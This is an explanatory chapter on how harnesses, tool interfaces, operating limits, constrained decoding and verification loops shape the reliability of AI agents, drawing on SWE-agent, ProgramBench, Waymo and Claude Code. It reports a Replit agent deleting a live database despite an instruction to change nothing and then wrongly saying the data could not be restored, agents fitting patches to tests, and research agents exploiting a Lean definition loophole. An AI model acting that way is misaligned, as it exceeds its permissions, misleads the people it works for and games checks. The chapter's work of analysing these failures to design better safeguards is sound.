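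When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and significantly worse at naming conditions.

The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The participants had the full scenario in front of them but left facts out because they didn't realise which ones mattered. Doctors deal with this by interviewing patients.

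Omitted facts explain only part of the failure. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, about 26 points less often than when they were given the full scenarios. That gap reflects both omissions and the models' own mistakes. The larger loss, of at least 34 points, came later, when participants left correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and participants were poor at choosing between them. Asking better questions would therefore not be enough without clearer answers.

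The trial took place in 2024, and current models may ask more questions and explain better, but its findings about simulated users are still relevant to testing. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with simulated patients, relevant conditions appeared in 60.7% of final answers, far more than with real people. The simulated scores also did not predict which scenarios people would find hard. Most of the conversation tests described above use simulated users, so they may underestimate how often a needed fact never reaches the model.

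### Facts buried in too much text

A model can also fail to use a fact that is in its input. If the dog's weight appears once in 200 pages of records, the context is sufficient, but the model may overlook it. Joren and colleagues mention that models are known to tend to miss facts in the middle of long inputs, and Laban and colleagues found that models similarly neglect the middle messages in conversations. An engineer can check for this by giving the model only the passage that contains the fact. If the answer is then correct, the surrounding text caused the error.

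Strong models now retain earlier evidence fairly well. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether personal assistants still use earlier evidence as the state of a conversation changes. GPT-5 scored 94.0% on retention, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73.9%. As conditions changed, Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly confused the sources of its evidence instead of declining to answer. The test varies more than input length, so these scores are only a rough guide to how well the models find facts in long documents.

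Retrieving less text lowers the risk that a model overlooks a needed fact but raises the risk that the fact is left out. Coding agents face the same trade-off when they compress their input. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit on retrieved text from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens (word fragments) modestly increased the share of questions for which the text contained enough information to answer. Raising it from 6,000 to 10,000 had almost no effect on that share.

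## Tools and interfaces

The tools through which a model reads and acts can change how well a system works even if the model stays the same.

### Between two model calls

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the harness into six parts: an observation interface, which presents the outside world in a form the model can use; a context manager, which chooses what goes into the next input; a control loop; an action interface; a store for anything that has to outlast a single call; and a part that checks and restricts the agent's work.

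In the coding agent that was repairing British dates, these parts do five jobs between model calls. If any of these jobs is done badly, a capable model can fail.

1. Turn text into an action. The model asks to replace lines 40 to 44 of a file, and the harness makes the edit. If the file viewer shows no line numbers, the model has to count lines, and a correct fix can end up in the wrong place.
2. Return results and errors. A search-and-replace command often prints nothing, whether it changed ten lines or found no match. If the harness passes on the empty output, the model may continue as if the edit had worked.
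3. Store state. The harness keeps the plan, the edited files and the test results. If it keeps a failed test from before the edit without marking it as old, the model may go on trying to fix a bug that is already gone.
4. Decide whether to stop. A low limit on steps, time or cost can cut off a sound repair halfway through.
5. Select the next input. The harness may bury the one useful error message under old file listings, or cut it out altogether.

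Guo and colleagues argue that many failures in long tasks are partly failures of legibility, in which the information the model needs is missing, out of date or hard to find among irrelevant material.

In spring 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, kept losing the reasoning behind its earlier steps. A model's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, where the model can use it on later turns. On March 26, Anthropic began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so that they would resume faster. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that a bug repeated the clearing on every later turn, which made the agent seem forgetful and repetitive.

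This was one of three product changes behind six weeks of complaints, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains. The model's weights had not changed. In another of these changes, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort because the interface seemed to freeze while the model was thinking. Users then reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change about a month later. The reported symptoms varied widely because each change affected different users at different times.

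### SWE-agent

Guo and colleagues credit *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) with the first experimental evidence that interface design matters. Yang's team kept the model fixed, mainly using GPT-4 Turbo, and redesigned the tools it used to read and change code. They tested the parts of the design on 300 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects.

The baseline agent used an ordinary Linux shell, a text interface for running commands. SWE-agent added a few simpler commands. Its file viewer showed 100 numbered lines at a time and how many lines were above and below them. Its editor replaced a range of lines in one step, then displayed the result. Its search commands listed the matches if there were 50 or fewer, and otherwise suggested a narrower query. A linter, a program that detects errors in code, rejected any edit that introduced a serious error and showed the model what had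 gone wrong.

With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0% of the tasks, compared with 11.0% through the shell. The paper's introduction reports a larger gain of 10.7 points, but that figure compares SWE-agent, which had a worked example in its input, with a shell agent that had none.

Yang and colleagues then changed one part of SWE-agent at a time.

| Change to SWE-agent | Tasks solved | Difference (points) |
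|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | – |
| No edit command | 10.3% | −7.7 |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% | −6.0 |
| No search commands | 15.7% | −2.3 |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% | −3.7 |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% | −5.3 |
| All earlier tool results kept in full | 15.0% | −3.0 |
| No worked example | 16.3% | −1.7 |

A tool that suits people can work badly for a model. Yang and colleagues gave an agent a search tool that showed one match at a time, modelled on the search in editors such as Vim and VS Code, where a person presses "next" until something looks right. The agent did worse with this tool than with no search commands. It tended to go through every match, which used up its budget and filled its input.

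The linter matters because editing errors tend to lead to more errors. In a larger set of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs included at least one failed edit. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but after one failure the chance dropped to 57.2%. Some of that drop is probably because edits that fail once tend to be harder.

The smaller differences in the table could be chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 runs on a related benchmark and found that single-run scores had standard deviations of more than 1.5 points, even at the setting that minimises random word choice. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of at least 2.1 points, so a 3-point loss is weak evidence, while losses of 6 or 7.7 points are hard to explain by chance.

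Many tasks remained unsolved even with better tools. About half of those ended with a fix that was wrong or too narrow, and another 23.4% with a series of failed edits. SWE-agent also solved 13.0% of the tasks with Claude 3 Opus, but Yang and colleagues give no shell-only score for that model, so the result doesn't show how much the tools helped.

### Adding components one at a time

GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and newer ones might not need such help. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, tested this with two much stronger models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. (They also compared existing harnesses across ten models, which is a separate study.)

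They used all 200 tasks in ProgramBench. In each one, the agent receives a working program that it can run and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. This can take tens of thousands of lines of code. The researchers started from mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a command line, and built five kinds of component that they could switch on separately:

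- File tools: four structured commands for reading, writing, editing and finding files.
- Context compression: large tool outputs go into files, leaving only a short preview in the model's input. If the history grows too long, the harness shortens old messages and, as a last resort, has a model summarise them.
- Planning: a to-do list of up to ten items, with reminders to update it.
- Subagents: separate model runs that start with an empty history, do one part of the work and return a report. General subagents cover the usual stages of software development, such as architecture design and defect repair. Task-specific ones study the original program's behaviour, compare the new program with it, and review the final submission.
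- Skills: written guides, for example on diagnosing build errors, that the model can load when it needs them.

The table shows how each component changed the results compared with the minimal harness. In cells with two figures, the first is for Qwen and the second for DeepSeek.

| Added component | Score, Qwen (points) | Score, DeepSeek (points) | Tool calls | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
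| File tools | +4.57 | +3.54 | +16%, +12% | +8%, +19% |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 | +116%, +73% | +7%, −10% |
| General subagents | Loss | Loss | +51%, +83% | +10%, +52% |
| Planning | Small gain | Small gain | 0%, +1% | +21%, +4% |
| Skills | Gain | Larger gain | +5%, −1% | +13%, +3% |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 | −40%, −69% | −54%, −77% |
| All components | +7.37 | +6.21 | +131%, +84% | +16%, +7% |

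The full set raised Qwen's score from 42.88 to 50.25 and DeepSeek's from 45.14 to 51.35. These gains were about four fifths of the gain from switching to Claude Code, a complete commercial harness.

Extra activity can't explain these gains, because general subagents made DeepSeek use 83% more tool calls and 52% more input, yet its score fell. Hu and colleagues think the task-specific subagents helped by directing the extra work at what the task required. The three subagents' roles fit ProgramBench closely, so they might do little for an agent that books flights. This is less of a drawback for a narrow system, because its developers know the task in advance and can design subagents for it.

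The loss from context compression is harder to explain. Hu and colleagues think compression removed requirements and debugging details that the agent needed later. However, the harness was set to compress the history only at 350,000 tokens, and without compression the average input per step was about 38,000 tokens for Qwen and 71,000 for DeepSeek. Full summaries were therefore probably rare, and the short previews of tool outputs may have caused more of the loss. The agents also took 41% and 62% fewer steps with compression, so some of the loss may come from unfinished work, though missing information could have caused them to stop early.

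SWE-agent had shown the opposite pattern, scoring three points higher when it shortened all but the last five tool results to one line each. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the tasks also differ. An agent fixing one bug can discard most of what it has read, while an agent rebuilding a whole program may need a detail from 80 steps earlier.

The separate gains from file tools and task-specific subagents sum to 10.5 points for Qwen and 8.0 for DeepSeek, more than the full set of components achieved. The full set also includes the two components that lowered scores on their own. A version without them might do better, but Hu and colleagues report results only for single components and for all of them together.

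Both models gained and lost from the same components, so the main results are less likely to be noise. The ranking of file tools and task-specific subagents is less certain because they are only about one point apart. The experiment also used only one benchmark, and both models ran without extended reasoning.

### Too many probes and too few

Hu and colleagues read failed and low-scoring runs to identify problems with the minimal harness. To copy a program, an agent first has to probe it by running it on chosen inputs and recording the outputs. Some agents ran many detailed probes, missed the program's main functions, and then had to write the code in a hurry. Others ran a few probes, assumed they understood the program, and checked the finished copy with only a handful of simple tests.

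Two cases show how the full harness changed this behaviour. The program jq processes structured data, and calcurse is a calendar.

| Program | Harness | Probes | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| jq | Minimal | 133 | 1,602 of 6,491 (24.7%) |
| jq | Full | 43 | 4,425 of 6,491 (68.2%) |
| calcurse | Minimal | 3 | 1,231 of 1,994 (61.7%) |
| calcurse | Full | 45 | 1,499 of 1,994 (75.2%) |

The full harness cut the number of probes by two thirds for jq and raised it fifteenfold for calcurse, and both copies improved. A fixed rule such as "probe more" would have helped only with calcurse. The change is probably due to a subagent in the full harness whose only job is to study the original program. It starts with a clean history and has to return a report, so it has a reason both to investigate and to stop.

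The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the harness helps this much. Across Qwen's runs, though, task-specific subagents and the full harness each made both extremes less common. The full harness also raised the typical number of probes.

### Memory and time limits

The memory and processing power available to an agent's container can also change results. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks with recommended resources for each. It compared the same Claude model in the same harness under six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit.

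Under strict enforcement, the system killed any container that exceeded its recommended memory, even briefly, and 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. Allowing three times the recommended resources cut these errors to 2.1%, but success rates barely changed (p = 0.40) because most of the agents that crashed had not been on track to solve the task.

Above that level, the extra resources let agents solve more tasks. Removing the limit entirely cut errors by another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4 points. The total gain over strict enforcement was 6 points (p < 0.01), about as much as all of Hu and colleagues' components added on their benchmark. In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised success by only 1.54 points, because those tasks need fewer resources.

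In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing many data-science packages. This works under a generous memory limit, but under a tight one the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need very little memory. A team could therefore rank two models differently depending on the memory limit, and should test them under the limit it will use in practice.

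Time limits also seem to affect scores, though the evidence is less clear. In its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gives the model a Terminal-Bench 2.0 score of 82% under the standard time limits. The score rose to 92.1% when Anthropic allowed four hours per task, roughly four times the standard limit. GPT-5.4 rose from 68.3% to 75.3%. But Anthropic also changed the benchmark to address ambiguous tasks and tight resource limits, so it's unclear how much of either gain came from the extra time. A fixed time limit also penalises a model that runs on slow servers, because the model completes fewer steps before time runs out.

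### A shopkeeper with better tools

Evidence from real deployments is messier than evidence from benchmarks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a small shop in the company's San Francisco office, run by a Claude model that found suppliers, set prices and dealt with customers. The shop lost money in the first phase, and Anthropic thought many of the model's mistakes very likely came from a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools.

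For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs gave the agent software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for checking prices, and a way to collect payment before ordering. The inventory system now always showed what each item had cost. The agent also had to use its research tools to check the price and delivery time of a new product before quoting either. The prices and delivery times it quoted went up but became more realistic. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic counts the enforced procedures among the most effective changes.

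Adding more agents had mixed results, as it did with the subagents in Hu and colleagues' experiment. A separate agent that designed and ordered custom merchandise did well, which Anthropic attributes partly to the clear division of roles. A "CEO" agent, meant to impose discipline, was less useful. After it was introduced, discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses.

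The effect of the new tools and procedures can't be separated from the effect of better models, because Anthropic replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5 while it kept changing the setup. The employees who bought from the agent also grew tired of pressing it for discounts. Some of the new tools must have helped, because no model can reliably avoid selling at a loss if it doesn't know what an item cost. Estimating how much they helped would require running the old and new models with both the old and new tools, and with similar customers.

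## Limits on inputs, outputs and actions

Developers can make a system more dependable by limiting the conditions it runs in, the outputs it can produce or the actions it can take. A limit can remove a whole class of errors, but it also stops the system from doing some work that it would have done well. The system can still take an action that is permitted but wrong.

Suppose 95% of a system's cases are routine and the rest are hard, and it fails on 1% of the routine cases and 20% of the hard ones. Its overall failure rate is 1.95%. Excluding the hard cases cuts the rate to 1%, but someone else then has to handle one case in twenty, including many that the system would have got right.

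### Where and when a driverless taxi may run

A system's operational design domain is the stated set of conditions under which it is designed to run. For an X-ray classifier, these conditions could be certain scanners and patient ages. For a driverless taxi, they include places, road types and weather.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has published the most evidence on how such limits work. Its cars can drive without a human only within a domain, a restricted set of areas or conditions, and must be able to stop safely if something fails. In California, the domain is part of the permit. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), a letter from the state's public utilities regulator, explains that a manufacturer must state the domain when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and needs approval before expanding the area. In late 2022, Waymo's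 domain covered San Francisco and part of neighbouring San Mateo County. The DMV added parts of Los Angeles in January 2024, San José in March 2025, and more of northern and southern California that November.

A developer can also shrink a system's domain after deployment. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and drove on. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), published by the federal road safety regulator NHTSA, describes the interim remedy. On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when and where the risk of flooding was high. This made the cars less likely to meet a flood while engineers worked on a permanent fix, but it didn't make them better at handling one.

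### Crash rates inside the domain

Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers over 271.3 million miles without anyone at the wheel, up to June 2026.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The first row corresponds to about three Waymo crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be chance. The counts include crashes that were not Waymo's fault. The human rates come from police records in the same areas, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Because people don't report every crash, Waymo adjusts the human rate for crashes with any injury upwards, but not the other two rates.

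The benefit depends on the type of crash. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, had earlier broken down crashes by type for 56.7 million miles. In the latest figures, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected for human drivers. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, with 88 against 169 expected, perhaps because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

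An independent comparison also favours Waymo, by a smaller margin. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In San Francisco, the reduction in reportable crashes was only 35%. Companies have to report far smaller incidents than people do, so the researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. They examined 736 public-road crashes from several companies and kept only 22% of them. A stricter or looser standard would have changed the result.

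These figures measure the whole system, including its remote staff and the choice of where to drive. Human drivers also drive in storms that keep Waymo's cars off the road, so easier conditions may account for some of the difference. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow, so the comparison can't show how safe the cars would be on freeways or in snow.

### A power cut in San Francisco

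On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

The cars did have a rule to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm their choices, and so many arrived at once that a backlog formed. The delays added to the congestion, and Waymo eventually suspended the service.

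Twenty people who each answer two requests a minute can clear 40 a minute. If 60 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. Staffing that is ample on a normal day can fall short in a citywide emergency because every car needs help for the same reason.

The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out, and a car that has lost its connection can't get help at all. Stopping to wait is safe only if the car isn't blocking a junction. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. In response to the outage, it gave the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

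### School buses and closed lanes

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles because they could stop correctly for a school bus and then drive on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how the system predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, a stopped car could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

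Narrowing the domain would have been a poor remedy because a taxi service can hardly avoid every street with a school bus. The system was also permitted to keep driving, which is normally useful.

Remote help didn't reliably prevent the error either. In January 2026, after the software fix, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from federal accident investigators, states that the assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began reviewing the fix in November 2026 because most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo responded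 that it had received no citations since March.

Some limits are hard to enforce because their boundaries move. In June 2026 Waymo recalled its software because its cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed, and it narrowed their scope of operation in the meantime. That November, California's DMV barred the cars from all the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three cars had entered an active closure on US Route 101, despite an earlier restriction and corrective work. A map can reliably exclude a whole freeway, but a road crew can close a lane at any time, and the car then has to recognise the closure itself. The ban prevents this error, but it also prevents freeway trips that the cars would have made safely.

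### Blocking invalid outputs

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time, so software can block invalid text before it appears. Developers first describe the valid outputs in a formal grammar, such as the rules for filling in a form. Constrained decoding then repeats these steps until the output is complete:

1. Run the model to get a probability p(t) for every possible next token t.
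2. Have a parser, a program that applies the grammar, read the text so far and list the tokens that may come next.
3. Set the probability of every other token to zero.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again, and choose a token.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes the parser's role and notes that the method needs access to the model's probabilities.

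Suppose a clinic's message sorter may output only "urgent" or "routine", each a single token. For one message, the model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.15, "routine" 0.05 and "unclear" 0.80. The software removes "unclear" and divides the other two by 0.20, giving 0.75 for "urgent" and 0.25 for "routine". This guarantees a valid label but discards the most useful information, that the message was probably unclear. Allowing "unclear" as a third label would preserve it.

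A grammar can guarantee that brackets match, but many grammatically correct programs still don't compile. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler et al., 2025) extended the method to types, the rules about which kinds of value can go where. Suppose a TypeScript program needs a number, and the variable "name" holds text. Banning "name" would be too strict, because "name.length" is a number, so the software has to work out whether any continuation could still produce the right type.

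Type constraints more than halved compile errors across a varied set of models and consistently increased the share of programs that worked. The gain in working programs is smaller than the cut in compile errors. If 10 programs in 100 fail to compile and another 30 compile but give wrong results, preventing six of the compile errors can add at most six working programs, because the 30 wrong programs already satisfy the type rules.

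### How masking distorts whole outputs

Removing invalid tokens can also make a model choose a valid output to which it gives a very low probability. Suppose a shop sells only blue mugs and red plates. A customer's message is hard to read, and the model gives "blue plate" a probability of 59%, "red plate" 40% and "blue mug" 1%. The model picks "blue" as the first word 60% of the time, and the grammar allows it because "blue mug" is valid. The only word allowed next is "mug", so the system orders a blue mug 60% of the time. If it had compared only the two valid orders, it would have chosen the red plate about 98% of the time.

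*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that this happens because the algorithm commits to a beginning even if its most probable continuations are errors. The parser checks whether a valid ending exists, not how probable it is.

*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives a purely mathematical example. A model gives equal probability to every five-digit string of zeros and ones. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. Each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. Under constrained decoding, the first digit is 0 half the time and the grammar then forces the remaining digits to be 0, so 00000 appears with a probability of 1/2.

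A faithful method would keep the relative probabilities of valid outputs the same as in the original model, which is the goal *AdapTrack* (2025) sets. The simplest way is to let the model write freely and retry until an output is valid. In the shop, where 41% of outputs are valid, this takes about 2.4 attempts on average, but it would take a million if only one output in a million were valid. Calculating the right probabilities directly requires adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation, which is generally impractical. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the constraint in place and rewards complete outputs, so the model can learn to avoid openings that lead to bad outputs.

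### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

Whether a strict output format makes a model less accurate is disputed, partly because imposing a format often changes several things at once. One concern is that a form with a single answer field leaves the model no room to work through a problem. If the model has to write "diagnosis" first and "reasons" second, the reasons come too late to improve the diagnosis. Putting the reasons first, or enforcing the format only after the model has finished reasoning, avoids this while keeping the format strict.

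Other losses come from how software enforces the format. Models often use tokens that combine several characters, such as a quotation mark and a comma. If the software requires the quotation mark to be a separate token, the model has to produce an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, even though the resulting text looks the same. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) finds that this mismatch can significantly reduce accuracy and proposes an algorithm that enforces the format while interfering with the model's output as little as possible.

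These explanations suggest that much of the harm is avoidable, but the format itself may still cause some. A fair test would give the model the same question, fields and room to reason, with and without the constraint, and would count unreadable answers as failures.

### Limits on what an agent can do

An agent's mistakes can do more damage than a badly formatted answer. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, who had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it by rolling the database back. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that such a deletion should never have been possible and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

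Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was only text in the model's input. To actually prevent changes, the harness or the database has to enforce the limit.

| Limit | What it bounds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: only the access that the task needs | Which files, accounts and systems an error can reach | Damage within that access |
| Reversible operations, such as archiving instead of deleting | How long the damage lasts | Damage that nobody notices until the backups have expired |
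| Spending caps | How much money an error can cost | Bad purchases below the cap |
| Confirmation before destructive steps | Errors that a person would recognise | Wrong approvals and long waits |

Separate databases are a form of least privilege. An agent with no password for the live database can't delete it, whatever the model outputs. The rollback limited the damage by making the deletion reversible. Some actions can't be reversed, such as emailing out a customer's private data, but holding outgoing email for ten minutes gives someone a chance to stop the message.

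Spending caps need to cover totals as well as single payments. If a customer-service agent may refund up to $50 at a time, a faulty loop that issues 1,000 refunds can still cost $50,000. A daily cap of $500 would stop the loop after ten $50 refunds, but it would also delay legitimate refunds on a busy day.

Confirmation is the most flexible of these limits, because a person can approve an unusual but correct action that a fixed rule would block. But it depends on that person having time and giving the right answer, and Waymo's experience shows how both can fail. If only 20 of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are destructive, a reviewer who is asked about only those 20 has far more time for each than one who is asked about all 1,000.

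An agent under all four limits can still do its job badly. A coding agent repairing British dates might have access to only one file, work on a disposable copy, and need approval before release. It could still write code that swaps the day and month in dates that were already correct. The code would be valid and every action permitted, so finding the error requires checking what the code does.

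## Checking the output: tests, proof checkers and retries

A harness can check finished work automatically and have the model try again if it fails. The loop has three steps:

1. The model produces an output, such as a patch that repairs British dates.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects it. The verifier can be a test suite, a proof checker, a second model or a person.
3. If the verifier accepts the output, the harness delivers it. Otherwise the harness asks for another attempt, often with the error message included.

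### How much accepted work is correct

Let p be the share of the model's outputs that are correct, s the rate at which the verifier accepts correct work, and f the rate at which it accepts wrong work. A fraction ps of all outputs is both correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)f is wrong but accepted anyway. The share of accepted work that is correct is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs (s = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2). If the model is right half the time (p = 0.5), the verifier accepts 475 correct outputs and 100 wrong ones out of 1,000, so 83% of accepted outputs are correct. If a distribution shift then lowers p to 0.1, the same verifier accepts 95 correct outputs and 180 wrong ones, so only 35% of accepted outputs are correct. The disease detector's alarms became unreliable in a screening programme for the same reason.

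Retries do not raise this share. If attempts at a task are independent and equally likely to succeed, the first accepted output has the same chance of being correct however many rejected attempts came before it. With p = 0.1 and one attempt per task, 9.5% of tasks end with correct accepted work, 18% with wrong accepted work and the rest with no accepted work. With unlimited retries, every task ends with accepted work, after 3.6 attempts on average, but about 65% of it is wrong, the same share as with one attempt.

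Lowering f, the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, makes accepted work more reliable. With f = 0, all accepted work is correct, and a weak model only takes more time, about 10.5 attempts per task in this example. To make 95% of accepted work correct when the model is right 10% of the time (p = 0.1), the verifier would have to accept no more than about 0.6% of wrong outputs. Raising s, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, to 1 would only increase the correct share of accepted work from 35% to 36%.

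### When retries make the results worse

Real tasks differ in difficulty. The easy ones tend to pass early, so later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, on which the model is more often wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, describe this with a simple calculation. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, they classed 58% of a set of short programming tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accepted all correct programs and a quarter of the wrong ones. Their values give these results:

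| Attempt | Tasks still open | Accepted and correct | Accepted but wrong | Share of newly accepted work that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |

With unlimited attempts, 72% of tasks would end with a correct program and 28% with a wrong one. Whether that is better than stopping early depends on how much harm a wrong program does. If it does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after one attempt.

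Stroebl and colleagues found a similar pattern in real samples. They generated 200 programs per task, accepted or rejected them with the original tests, and checked their correctness with a much larger hidden set of tests. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o with any number of attempts. Much of this follows from the acceptance formula, since a lower p means that a larger share of accepted outputs are wrong, even if every model's errors are equally easy to catch.

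Stroebl and colleagues assume that all models face the same tests, the tests never reject correct work, and attempts are independent and cost nothing. Their models are now old, but the limit applies to models of any age whenever f is above zero and repeated attempts don't improve p.

Agents often do better than independent attempts, because they can read an error message and fix the cause. But they can also fit their work to the tests. In an experiment in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), models revised code using automatically generated tests. Before revision, 229 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's patches passed those tests, but 50 of them failed the benchmark's hidden tests. After revision, 251 passed, but 64 of them failed the hidden tests. Revision therefore increased the number of accepted patches by 22 but the number of correct ones by only 8. For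 GPT-4o, the increases were 22 and 9.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker comes closest to f = 0. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics as code, every step of a proof must follow from axioms, definitions and earlier results by fixed rules. A program checks each step in the same way, regardless of how the proof was found.

In September 2026, OpenAI used AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. The agents proved that this can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the successful group had about 10,000 agents running at once and exchanged 2.7 million messages. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra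 then took 17 hours to write it in Lean and verify it.

Nobody has to read those messages or estimate how often the agents were wrong. If only one attempted proof in a million were correct, a checker with f = 0 would still accept only correct ones, but the search would take more attempts. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the Lean version is public, so anyone can rerun the check instead of taking OpenAI's word. According to Quanta Magazine, the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

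People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they meant. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal statements, has had several such mismatches. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers is also quick to solve. An error in the collection's version made every problem count as quickly checkable, so any problem already known to have no quick solution could have been used to "prove" that P and NP differ. One version of the Navier–Stokes entry required only a proof that at least one of the official alternatives holds. Since the alternatives include opposite answers, this could be proved without any fluid dynamics. OpenAI proved a specific alternative, so that loophole doesn't affect its result.

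Models do use such loopholes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) mentions a group of research agents whose work Lean accepted on 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. Measured against the formal statements, f was zero, but it was clearly higher if we count results that weren't what people wanted.

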